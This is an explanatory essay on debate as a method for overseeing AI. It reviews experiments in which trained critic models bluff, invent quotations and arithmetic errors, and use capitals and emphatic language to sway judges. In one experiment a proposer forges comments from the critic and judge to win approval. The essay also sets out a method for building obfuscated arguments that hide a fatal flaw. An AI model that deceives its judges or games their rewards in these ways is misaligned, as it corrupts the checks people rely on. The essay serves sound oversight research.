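A better proposer can give the critic more reason to make things up. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge rejects every incorrect solution the critic attacks and half of the correct ones it attacks. A critic that attacks only incorrect solutions wins 30% of its debates, while a critic that attacks everything wins 65%. If the proposer improves until 90% of its solutions are correct, the honest critic wins only 10%, but the critic that attacks everything still wins 55%. The gain from dishonesty has grown from 35 to 45 percentage points.

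This makes the first explanation convincing, although no run tested it by changing the critic's reward. The second is less certain because the critic speaks last in both versions of the debate, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the order matters. The back-stab depends on having the last word, but harsh criticism might work nearly as well if the proposer could answer it, especially on a judge that responds to tone. Honest persuasion also seems to be harder to learn. When Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly.

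Wells and colleagues presented their results as an illustration and listed several limits:

- They showed a single random seed for each set of runs. Their other experiments were consistent with these, but they had not yet done a larger analysis.
- They used one dataset, whose answers are easy to score. The research tasks they care about are much less clear-cut.
- Each piece of writing, including the debaters' private reasoning, could be at most 768 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).
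- They spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for consultancy, so the comparison may flatter debate.

The last limit weakens the claim that debate beats consultancy more than it weakens the evidence about the critic. The critic learned to mislead the judge even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth. The short reasoning could affect both results, because a critic with little room to locate a mistake has more reason to rely on rhetoric, and a 40-step plan would make that problem worse.

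### Why the proposals kept improving

The proposer learns to write better solutions even as the judge rejects more of the good ones, because training compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates per problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its eight rewards. Training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. If the judge becomes harsher towards all eight, the average drops too, so an attempt can still score above it.

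Suppose that four of the eight solutions are correct. Before the critic becomes manipulative, the judge accepts correct solutions 90% of the time and incorrect ones 30% of the time. Later, it accepts correct ones only 20% of the time and incorrect ones 5%. With a reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, the expected rewards are:

| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution | Average of the eight | Correct, relative to average | Incorrect, relative to average |
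|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| **After** | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | +0.075 | −0.075 |

The judge now rejects four out of five correct solutions, but correct solutions still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones, so training pushes the proposer toward correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that also studies debate training, likewise argues that the judge's accuracy doesn't have to rise as long as its verdicts are informative on average.

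The push is weaker, though, because the difference from the average is only a quarter of what it was, and single verdicts are noisy. In about a third of these groups of eight, the judge would reject every solution, so the proposer would learn nothing from that problem. If the critic got so good that the judge rejected everything, the proposer would stop learning.

Training could also favour worse plans over better ones. Suppose a proposer admits in an honest hospital plan that the changeover might take three hours, but promises two in a misleading version. The critic quotes the admission, and the judge accepts the honest plan 5% of the time and the misleading one 10%. The misleading plan then has the higher expected reward, so the proposer learns to hide its doubts. It could also learn to be vague, since a plan with fewer details gives the critic less to quote. The risk is smaller in mathematics,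 where a judge can check parts of the working against the answer, than in planning, where a judge has more trouble telling candour from weakness.

The comparison also works only if some of the attempts are good. If all eight plans copy the doses and drop the flag at step 23, any differences in their rewards must come from something else, such as how confidently they describe the training of night staff. The proposer will then get better at whatever earned the higher rewards and keep the fatal flaw.

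Relative scores are not enough for a hospital that uses the verdict to decide whether to carry out a plan. Suppose 700 of 1,000 plans are sound, and the judge accepts 20% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. It accepts 155 plans, and 140 of them, or 90%, are sound, so the hospital can usually trust an acceptance. But 560 of the 845 plans it rejects, or 66%, are also sound. The same judge could be good enough to train a proposer and still lead the hospital to discard most of its good plans.

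### Whether the critic needs training at all

If training makes the critic manipulative, one option is to train only the proposer. Arcadia Alignment compared training the critic with leaving it untrained, without updating any model's weights. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It then imitated training the proposer by favouring the solutions the judge rated highest, and training the critic by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating.

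The problems came from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, when there was no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest increased the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Optimizing the critic as well made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the three domains, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all, even an unoptimized one.

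That is only moderate evidence against training critics. The main experiment had 28 problems, and the researchers thought that stronger pressure on the proposer might make a stronger critic necessary. Their method also chooses separately for each problem, so it can't show whether a critic would develop a habit that works on all of them, such as the harsh tone in Wells and colleagues' runs. The unoptimized critic's instructions forbade it to concede that a solution was correct, so it wasn't neutral.

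On some problems, the optimized critic did help, mainly because it was better at producing numerical counterexamples. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. In the simplest disputed case, a walk that starts in the middle of a line of three points, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge was 59% in favour of the program. With a stronger critique that gave the correct answer as 4, the judge's support fell to zero.

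The program and the critique were both wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. Choosing critiques by their effect on the judge favoured one that confidently gave a wrong number, and the program it criticized happened to be faulty. A critic could have made the same mistake, just as convincingly, against a program that correctly returned 5.

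## Limits on the critic and the proposer's right of reply

A critic who reads a finished plan before attacking it has an advantage over an equally skilled proposer. The critic needs only one objection that will work on the judge and can choose it to suit the plan, while the proposer has to write a plan that survives whichever objection the critic chooses. Word limits, penalties and letting the proposer reply could all reduce this advantage, but each can also make it harder to expose a fatal flaw.

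### The advantage of moving second

Arcadia Alignment writes the contest as a max-min problem. Let *J*(*a*, *c*) be the judge's confidence in plan *a* after reading criticism *c*. The critic picks the criticism that makes *J* as low as possible for the plan it has been given. The proposer, expecting this, picks the plan whose lowest score is highest:

max over *a* of [ min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*) ]

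Suppose the hospital's proposer can submit either the sound plan or the flawed one. The sound plan says openly that night staff train two days before the switch, while the flawed plan is vague about training. The critic can say that step 23 drops the flag, that the night staff train too late, or that the plan lacks full validation. The judge's confidence, in invented figures, is:

| | "Step 23 drops the flag" | "Night staff train too late" | "Not fully validated" | Lowest |
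|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound plan, no reply** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.30** |
| **Flawed plan, no reply** | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.65 | **0.35** |
| **Sound plan, with reply** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | **0.75** |
| **Flawed plan, with reply** | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | **0.40** |

Without a reply, the critic attacks the sound plan over training and the flawed plan over the flag. The proposer does better with the flawed plan, which gets 0.35 against 0.30 for the sound one. If the critic had to commit to a criticism before seeing the plan, it would choose the one about the flag, and the proposer would submit the sound plan and get 0.50. Moving second is therefore worth 0.15 to the critic, and in this example it also changes which plan the proposer prefers.

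A reply adds a third choice, in which the proposer picks the answer that raises the judge's confidence most. For the sound plan, it can quote the part of step 23 that reads the flag, or point out that two days' training was enough for the last software change. For the flawed plan, its best answer about the flag is to mention the trial run in which every dose matched, which raises the judge's confidence only from 0.35 to 0.40. The proposer now prefers the sound plan.

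In this model a reply can't hurt the proposer, because the proposer could always say nothing. But it can help a flawed plan as much as a sound one. If the judge had found the trial run convincing and gone up to 0.80, the flawed plan would have been the better choice again. A right of reply improves the plans only if true answers persuade the judge more than false ones do.

A longer plan increases the critic's advantage because it offers more points to criticize. If each possible criticism of a sound plan has an independent 3% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one would work is 26% with ten criticisms and 70% with 40.

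### A cap on the critique

Kenton and colleagues ran into this problem in their mathematics experiment. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

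In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no word limit. They grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long critiques. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. The limits applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to Alice's solution, and Bob could still reason privately at any length.

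With these limits, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer than it did without a critic. The two-point gain in Alice's peak accuracy closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they note that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

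When the model was trained without Bob as a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from him or the judge into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge accepted one solution that gave a wrong count of the orders in which a secretary could type some letters, followed by a fake comment in which Bob could find no flaws. As training went on, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

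The evidence for the cap itself is weaker. Kenton and colleagues mention the unlimited runs only as preliminary experiments. They also pooled the runs with different limits, after checking that these had similar peaks and training patterns. The results therefore don't show whether 50 words is better than 150, or at what length above 150 problems begin. The critics in Wells and colleagues' experiment had a limit of 768 tokens, perhaps 550 words, and still learned to mislead the judge. But that experiment also used different models, easier problems and a different judge, so the longer limit may not be the reason.

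Even within the cap, Bob became more aggressive when he was allowed more words. At 150 words, he used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

### Honest instructions and adversarial rewards

A cap on how much Bob writes does not control whether he is honest. Kenton and colleagues gave him two prompts. In the honest one, they called him an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth. In the adversarial one, they told him never to suggest that Alice was right and, if he could find no error, to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking.

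The two prompts led to the same behaviour. Early in training Bob often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because he earned more when the judge rejected the solution. He learned to point out steps Alice had skipped and to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

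The reward could also override dishonest instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and reached a similar peak accuracy, because correct solutions won more votes. But a Bob told to mislead a weakened judge invented arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept believing him. Training changes a debater's behaviour when a different behaviour would win more often, whatever the prompt says.

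This matters for the seemingly easier proposal of letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, instead of limiting an adversarial critic. They did not train their critic, so no reward for rejection discouraged it from agreeing. A hospital could use such an untrained critic on its plan. But if a laboratory then trained the critic to obtain rejections, Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that it would soon stop agreeing.

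### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues defend the one-sided critic. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob and any later turns. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. They consider the protocol to be working even if Bob lies, as long as Alice learns to give correct and honest answers. Bob's advantage from moving second may even be useful, because it forces Alice to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

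The results partly support this. When Bob had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. In the runs without a word limit, however, Alice's accuracy collapsed. A critic's lies harm training when they make the judge treat right and wrong solutions too similarly.

The defence also assumes that nobody relies on the verdict itself. A hospital would rely on it if it held a debate to decide whether to carry out a particular plan.

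Kenton and colleagues also criticize Bob's "silly, surface level attempts" to sway the judge, including capital letters and demands that it rule against Alice because of a catastrophic flaw. They worry that the word limit stops Bob from making some substantive criticisms, which could lead the judge to miss subtle flaws. The limit may therefore reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances.

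### What 150 words can convey about a 40-step plan

Shared out evenly, 150 words would give the critic fewer than four words per step, so it has to choose. For some fatal flaws this is no problem. The critic of the hospital's plan could write:

> Step 23 copies the dose column unchanged. One ward recorded daily totals in that column instead of single doses and flagged those records, but the step discards the flag. A patient who should get 100 mg three times a day would then be listed in the new database as needing 300 mg three times a day. Following any flagged record through step 23 would confirm or refute this.

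That takes about 50 words. It names the step, explains the harm and gives the judge a way to check.

Flaws that involve several steps are harder to explain. For example, step 8 might give every patient a new number, and step 31 might restore the latest prescriptions from a backup that still uses the old numbers. Some old numbers now belong to other patients, so those prescriptions go to the wrong people. The test at step 35 misses this because it only checks that all the prescriptions arrived. Each step looks reasonable by itself. The critic would have to explain what all three do, why the numbers overlap and why the test passes, and a judge who doesn't know how the databases work would need even more explanation.

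Trivial objections are short. "Night staff train only two days before the switch" is nine words, so a critic could fit 16 complaints of that length into 150 words. The cap therefore doesn't prevent nitpicking, and it restricts a critic explaining one complicated flaw more than a critic listing small ones.

In mathematics, a short critique can be enough because the judge can check it by calculation. In one of Kenton and colleagues' transcripts, Alice looked for the minimum of an expression and assumed that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. Bob pointed out in under 100 words that it couldn't. The judge then worked through several pages of algebra, confirmed that Bob was right and rejected the solution. A judge of the hospital's plan could check step 23 with a single record, but has no comparable way to work out whether tired nurses will cope with the new screens.

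Longer plans may need longer word limits, but these would also give a manipulative critic more room to mislead the judge. As a compromise, the critic could state the alleged flaw briefly and attach an appendix, which the judge would read only if the flaw, assuming it were real, would justify rejecting the plan. However, this would give the critic a reason to exaggerate the flaw so that the judge reads the appendix.

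### When a reply helps

A rebuttal lets the proposer correct a false criticism before the judge decides. In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from allowing a rebuttal, because the verdicts were already staying accurate. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest with a rebuttal, next longest with only a critique, and shortest with neither. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as she was under the ordinary judge without one.

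When Alice could not reply, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. When she could reply, she learned to use capitals, bold text and accusations too. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. In one debate, Bob had no error to report and urged the judge to examine how Alice had differentiated a function. She replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it was for, and the judge accepted her correct solution.

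Arcadia Alignment also tested replies, using the same stand-in for training as in its work on critics. The method is called *best-of-N* selection, and its simplest version generates *n* candidates and keeps the best. The researchers drew on a fixed pool of *N* candidates instead, which let them calculate each one's chance of selection. If *r* is a candidate's rank, with *N* for the best, the chance is:

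P(selected) = (*r* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats the candidate, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 candidates and *n* = 10, the top candidate has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a random pick. The researchers generated 20 replies to every critique, which brought the total to about 52,500 model calls per problem, at a cost of roughly $500. This helps explain why the experiment was so small.

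On the programming problems and visual puzzles, the proposer's solutions became more accurate with a critic, and more accurate still when the proposer could reply. Proposers given the same number of extra tokens to think with did worse than the debates, so the gains didn't come simply from the extra text.

On the third task, proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, adding a reply increased the judge's approval of the proofs but made the selected proofs less accurate. The max-min model predicts this if replies rescue wrong proofs more than right ones. The judge had to say in one word whether a proof would pass, and a weak model may struggle to tell a true claim about Lean from a confident false one. A judge who doesn't know how hospital databases work could have similar trouble assessing the proposer's answer to an objection about step 31.

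### Average criticism and worst-case criticism

Selecting the most persuasive replies made no detectable difference to accuracy, and neither did selecting the most damaging critiques. On the programming problems, stronger critics seemed to help a little when the proposer could reply, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A follow-up comment on the post suggests why. Extra critiques can help by allowing an average over many ordinary criticisms or by providing a more damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while searching for the most damaging critique had almost none, except on the programming problems with replies.

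For example, suppose a critic writes ten critiques of the sound hospital plan. Nine leave the judge 80% confident in the plan, and one, a clever falsehood, leaves the judge 10% confident. Of ten critiques of the flawed plan, four find the flaw and leave the judge at 10%, while six miss it and leave the judge at 80%. Judging each plan by its most damaging critique would score both at 10%, whereas averaging would separate them, with 73% for the sound plan and 52% for the flawed one. But if only one of the ten critiques found the flaw, the flawed plan would also average 73%, and the hospital would need to check that critique properly instead of relying on the average.

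Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the proposer and critic have to learn together, because in their preliminary experiments debates with a fixed critic did about as well as training with no critic, or worse. The two findings may be compatible. A proposer in training meets the same critic on thousands of problems and can learn what that critic misses, whereas best-of-N selection treats each problem separately and gives the proposer no chance to learn this. If this explanation is right, a hospital could use an untrained critic for a single plan, but a laboratory training a proposer would have to keep improving the critic.

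### False starts

Even a critic that finds the real flaw may fail to persuade the judge if it has already made false claims. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics had to work out their objections in front of the judge. They often presented several supposed flaws, realised they were mistaken, and only then reached a real one. The researchers note that the judge was very suspicious by then.

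One critic claimed that a program failed in a specific case, but when the critic worked through the numbers, the program gave the right answer. The critic then said that the program could still fail in some larger case. The program was in fact faulty, but the judge had just seen the critic's only evidence disproved and could reasonably have doubted the rest of the critique.

Private reasoning is an obvious remedy, and Kenton and colleagues allowed it. A hospital could also let the critic withdraw objections before the judge reads anything. If the critic first thinks that step 8 loses records, then suspects step 14, and then finds the problem in step 23, the judge would read only about step 23. This doesn't help if the critic misjudges which of its objections are sound, or if it keeps objections whether or not they are sound.

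### Penalties for spurious criticism

Kenton and colleagues suggest that new protocols, or extra rules for the judge, might reduce manipulation by the critic. They had already instructed their judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that Bob, the critic, looks for flaws even in correct solutions, but the weakened judge still believed his bluffs. Changing the critic's incentives may therefore work better than warning the judge.

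One way to limit the critic is to penalize it when somebody shows that its objection was false. Suppose a sound plan is rejected 55% of the time when the critic raises a false objection and 5% of the time when it stays silent. The critic earns 1 point for a rejection and loses points whenever the proposer exposes a false objection. If the proposer exposes 25% of false objections, any penalty above 2 points makes silence the better choice. If the proposer exposes only 5% of them, the penalty has to be above 10 points.

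A fine that large could silence true criticism too. Suppose a true objection to a fatal flaw wins 80% of the time, but 8% of the time the proposer makes it look false. With a fine of 10, the critic's expected reward for speaking up is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, so it has no incentive to point out the flaw. With a fine of 2, the expected reward is 0.64. Penalties work well only if exposing false objections is much easier than discrediting true ones.

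Scientific peer review offers a possible standard of proof. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes an automatic checker for reviewers' complaints that a paper leaves something out. The checker can mark a complaint as refuted only if it quotes at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program confirms that the words are there. In the hospital's debate, the proposer could refute the claim that step 23 drops the flag by quoting the instruction to read it. The same program could detect quotations that the critic invented, but it couldn't settle whether two days of training is enough, because the plan's text doesn't contain the answer.

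Many objections to a plan may never be settled. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a publishing system that penalises wrong criticisms, and the paper's analyses led to a lower penalty. They also found that criticisms rarely get settled, because few independent readers read the papers that deserve criticism, and no remedy fixed this satisfactorily. A debate at least guarantees one reader, the judge, but a judge who was fooled by an objection is poorly placed to decide later that it was spurious.

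If the true answers are available, the critic's reward can depend on whether its criticism helped. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to reconsider scientific answers, gives the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one and the largest penalty for the reverse. But Kenton and colleagues' critic learned only slowly from a related reward, and a hospital has no list of correct plans to train on.

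A reward for improving the plan doesn't need such a list. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward that gives the critic 1 if a revised answer is better than the original, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The judge compares the answers without seeing the critique, so the critic's capital letters can't sway the judge directly. This reward would suit repairable flaws, such as printed lists that are too short. But a critic that showed no version of the plan could work would earn nothing, because there would be no better version to compare.

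### Severity ratings

A debate could also require the critic to rate how serious each objection is, so that the judge doesn't give a late training session the same weight as a tripled dose. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses such ratings to choose training data. A critic model labels each flaw in an answer minor, moderate or severe, and the answer loses 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 points for it. The total penalty can't exceed 0.15 points, so the critic can change only close decisions.

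A cap on the total would stop a critic from getting a plan rejected with 16 small complaints. But with these numbers, three minor flaws count as much as one severe flaw, and one severe flaw isn't enough to reject an otherwise good answer. Judges should instead reject a plan for one proven fatal flaw, but never for trivial objections alone, however many there are.

Unlike the critic in that system, a critic in a debate gains from a rejection and would have an incentive to call everything fatal. To counter this, the rules could have the critic gain 1 when the judge upholds that label and lose 3 when the judge overrules it. Using the label would then raise the critic's expected score only if the critic is more than 75% sure that the judge will agree. That would discourage wild exaggeration, but also the reporting of fatal flaws that the judge is unlikely to understand.

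### Simultaneous closing statements

Another proposal is to have both sides write their closing statements simultaneously, without seeing each other's. It is aimed at critics that save their attack for the last turn, as Wells and colleagues' critics did. But a critic could still raise a new objection in its closing, and the proposer still couldn't answer it. The rules would also have to forbid new objections at that stage, and the judge would have to recognise and ignore them.

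The order in which the judge reads the closings can also matter. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 debates where the researchers didn't try to bias the judge, the figures were 75% and 32%. Speaking first was an advantage there, even though the second speaker could adapt to what the first had said. Moving second therefore doesn't always help the critic, and a hospital should vary which closing the judge reads first.

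Simultaneous turns remove only part of the effect of order. *When Order Matters* (2026) distinguishes a judge's preference for an earlier or later place in the order from the way each speaker's words change what later speakers write. If both sides write their closings at once, neither can adapt to the other's closing, but the critic has already adapted its attack to the plan.

The debate format may also favour some models over others. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared simultaneous and sequential debates and found that models mostly ranked the same for persuasiveness in both. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which did substantially better in simultaneous debates, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better in sequential ones. Changing the format could therefore give a hospital's proposer or critic an advantage without making either more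 truthful.

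## Flaws that neither debater can locate

Word limits, fines and rights of reply help most when one debater knows what is wrong with the plan. Sometimes neither knows, because the case for the plan is an obfuscated argument.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report that they found this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges. They had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tricks, but they had no rule to stop a dishonest debater from building an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and debaters could often still do this.

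### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano set out four conditions for an obfuscated argument:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search through it will probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

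The problem also depends on what the judge can learn. Honest arguments can be long too, and a few false steps could ruin them. A dishonest critic can therefore say the same thing about a true argument that an honest critic says about an obfuscated one, that it contains an error somewhere. The honest proposer would like to reply that the critic would have found any error. The problem arises when the proposer can't convince the judge of this, perhaps because it isn't true, because the proposer doesn't know whether it's true, or because the proposer knows it only from long experience that can't be turned into an argument.

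The judge then sees almost the same debate whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, because the steps it checks are all correct in the first case and almost all correct in the second. If the judge trusts such arguments, it will accept some bad plans, and if it distrusts them, it will reject some good ones. Buhl and colleagues note that if a debater must identify a flaw in the opponent's argument to avoid losing, the dishonest side can use obfuscation to force a draw.

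The dishonest debater is lying about the conclusion, but it may think that each step is probably true. In that case, nobody can catch it asserting a step that it knows to be false.

The tactic doesn't depend on vagueness either. Barnes and Christiano also had trouble with vague debaters, and addressed it with *cross-examination*, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement about what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its meaning in response. But a debater with an obfuscated argument can answer all of these questions precisely and consistently.

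Length alone doesn't make an argument obfuscated either. When a dishonest debater stalls, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, the honest debater knows the answer but needs more time to give it. More time doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater can't say specifically where the flaw is.

Finally, somebody may know where the flaw is and keep quiet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases. Moses knew what the phrases did, but the legislators who passed the laws didn't. An opponent with the same legal skill might have pointed them out. A better reward might persuade a critic to reveal a flaw it is hiding, but no reward can make it reveal where a flaw is if it doesn't know.

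### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for constructing these arguments. The debater starts with an answer it has to defend, which may be true or false, and then:

1. picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong;
2. makes sure that the claim would support the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say;
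3. argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer;
4. repeats the procedure many times.

Suppose the hospital's proposer has to defend the false answer that no patient's dose will change, and supports it by claiming that both databases use the same drug codes. Either this claim is false, or it is true and the doses change for some other reason, in which case the claim doesn't imply the answer. The critic would attack the claim if it were 95% sure that the codes differed, and the inference if it were 95% sure that they matched. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they match, it can't tell which to attack.

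The debater never has to decide where to put the error. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected many false claims from which a false answer follows easily.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where it is possible to count the false steps exactly. Let *F* be a false claim and *A* a proposition that seems 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater argues for *F* in two steps:

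(1) *A*

(2) *A* ⇒ *F*

The arrow means "if … then", and logicians count such a statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two steps is false. It's step (1) if *A* is false and step (2) if *A* is true.

The debater now defends each step with two more, using new propositions *B* and *C* that also seem 50% likely:

(1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*

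(1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

(2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

(2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

Steps (1.1) and (1.2) together imply (1), and steps (2.1) and (2.2) together imply (2). Again exactly one is false:

| If the facts are | The only false step is |
|---|---|
| ***A* false, *B* true** | (1.1) |
| ***A* false, *B* false** | (1.2) |
| ***A* true, *C* true** | (2.1) |
| ***A* true, *C* false** | (2.2) |

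If the three propositions are independent, each row has a 25% chance.

The same thing happens at every later split. To defend any claim *X*, the debater picks a proposition *P* and asserts *P* ⇒ *X* and (*P* ⇒ *X*) ⇒ *X*. If *X* is true, both statements are true, because an "if … then" statement with a true second part is always true. If *X* is false, exactly one of them is false. Either *P* ⇒ *X* is false, which makes the other statement true, or *P* ⇒ *X* is true, which makes the other statement false because its first part is true and its second part is false.

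Each round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, so each has less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checked 50 at random would find it about 5% of the time.

The critic could find the false claim much faster if it could determine whether the right propositions are true. Knowing whether *A* is true would tell it which half of the argument contains the error, and nine more such answers would lead it to the false claim. The tactic therefore works only if the propositions are too hard for the critic to settle. They also have to sound natural, since few judges would be impressed by a debater who asserted (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*.

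### Prime factors

Prime numbers are an example where the questions really are too hard. RSA-2048 is a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater proves that a standard test for primes is reliable and uses it to show that the number has such factors, without finding them.

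The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. It chooses *X* so that the error seems equally likely to be in either claim. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor RSA-2048, and such numbers are designed to be extremely difficult to factor.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends this to many intervals. The dishonest debater claims separately that each interval contains no prime factor. Because the number has only two prime factors, at most two of these claims are false. With 1,000 intervals, a critic who picked a claim at random would have at most a 0.2% chance of finding a false one.

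Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. Testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The honest debater might convince the judge that somebody would have found any mistake in the proof about the test, while the failure to find a factor means very little. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. But other cases are less obvious, and they point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

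### The physics debates

The researchers' practical examples come from debates about physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They took part in the debates along with colleagues and paid contractors. The first judges hired through the online platform Positly were often inattentive or poor at reasoning, so the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. These people also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

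Each debater stated a set of claims and could object to the opponent's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Barnes and Christiano drew the resulting arguments as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions beneath it are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer.

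In the trees built for false answers, there seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every point. Even at the first few branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of some honest trees for comparison, which show how the problem can lead to false rejection. In two trees, less than half of the argument took up about 30 points. At the ends of the branches, where the judge would have to decide, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Doubts that small add up, since 30 independent claims at 96% each have a 29% chance of all being true.

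A judge can't settle such a small disagreement by checking one claim. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge checks the claim and rewards whoever gave the result a higher probability, the dishonest debater will win 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule under which accurate probabilities score best on average. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but the judge may still need to check many claims before they can tell from the scores who is right.

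These trees show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the arguments would arise or win. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, they could build one for every physics question they were studying. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The advantage of obfuscation was less clear in free-form text debates, because dishonest debaters had plenty of other tricks there.

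Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a stronger view of the same experiments. They say obfuscation emerged naturally, and infer that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. That is plausible for models trained to win, since they will adopt whatever works. But the experiments are limited evidence for it, because they were a small set of debates run by researchers who were looking for weaknesses in the rules.

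### What happens to the theoretical promise

The original debate paper's analogy from complexity theory was based on a proof that debate could settle every question in the class *PSPACE*, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano's group extended this to *NEXP* by adding cross-examination. Every "yes" answer in NEXP has a proof that a computer could check, but the proof may be exponentially long.

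Such results depend on the critic knowing where to look. If every claim in an argument splits into two smaller claims, 40 rounds of splitting produce about a trillion final claims. A critic who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in 40 choices, but one who guesses at each split has about a one in a trillion chance of reaching it.

The proofs avoided this difficulty by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but Barnes and Christiano hoped that models would represent problems in clever ways that let them find the right branch anyway. They now consider that hope too optimistic. They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only answers to problems in the much smaller class *MA*. Those answers have complete proofs short enough for the judge to check, perhaps with the help of random choices.

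So debate might still help a judge with arguments that no unaided person could follow, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Debate might also help with an argument that stays correct unless many of its steps are false. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

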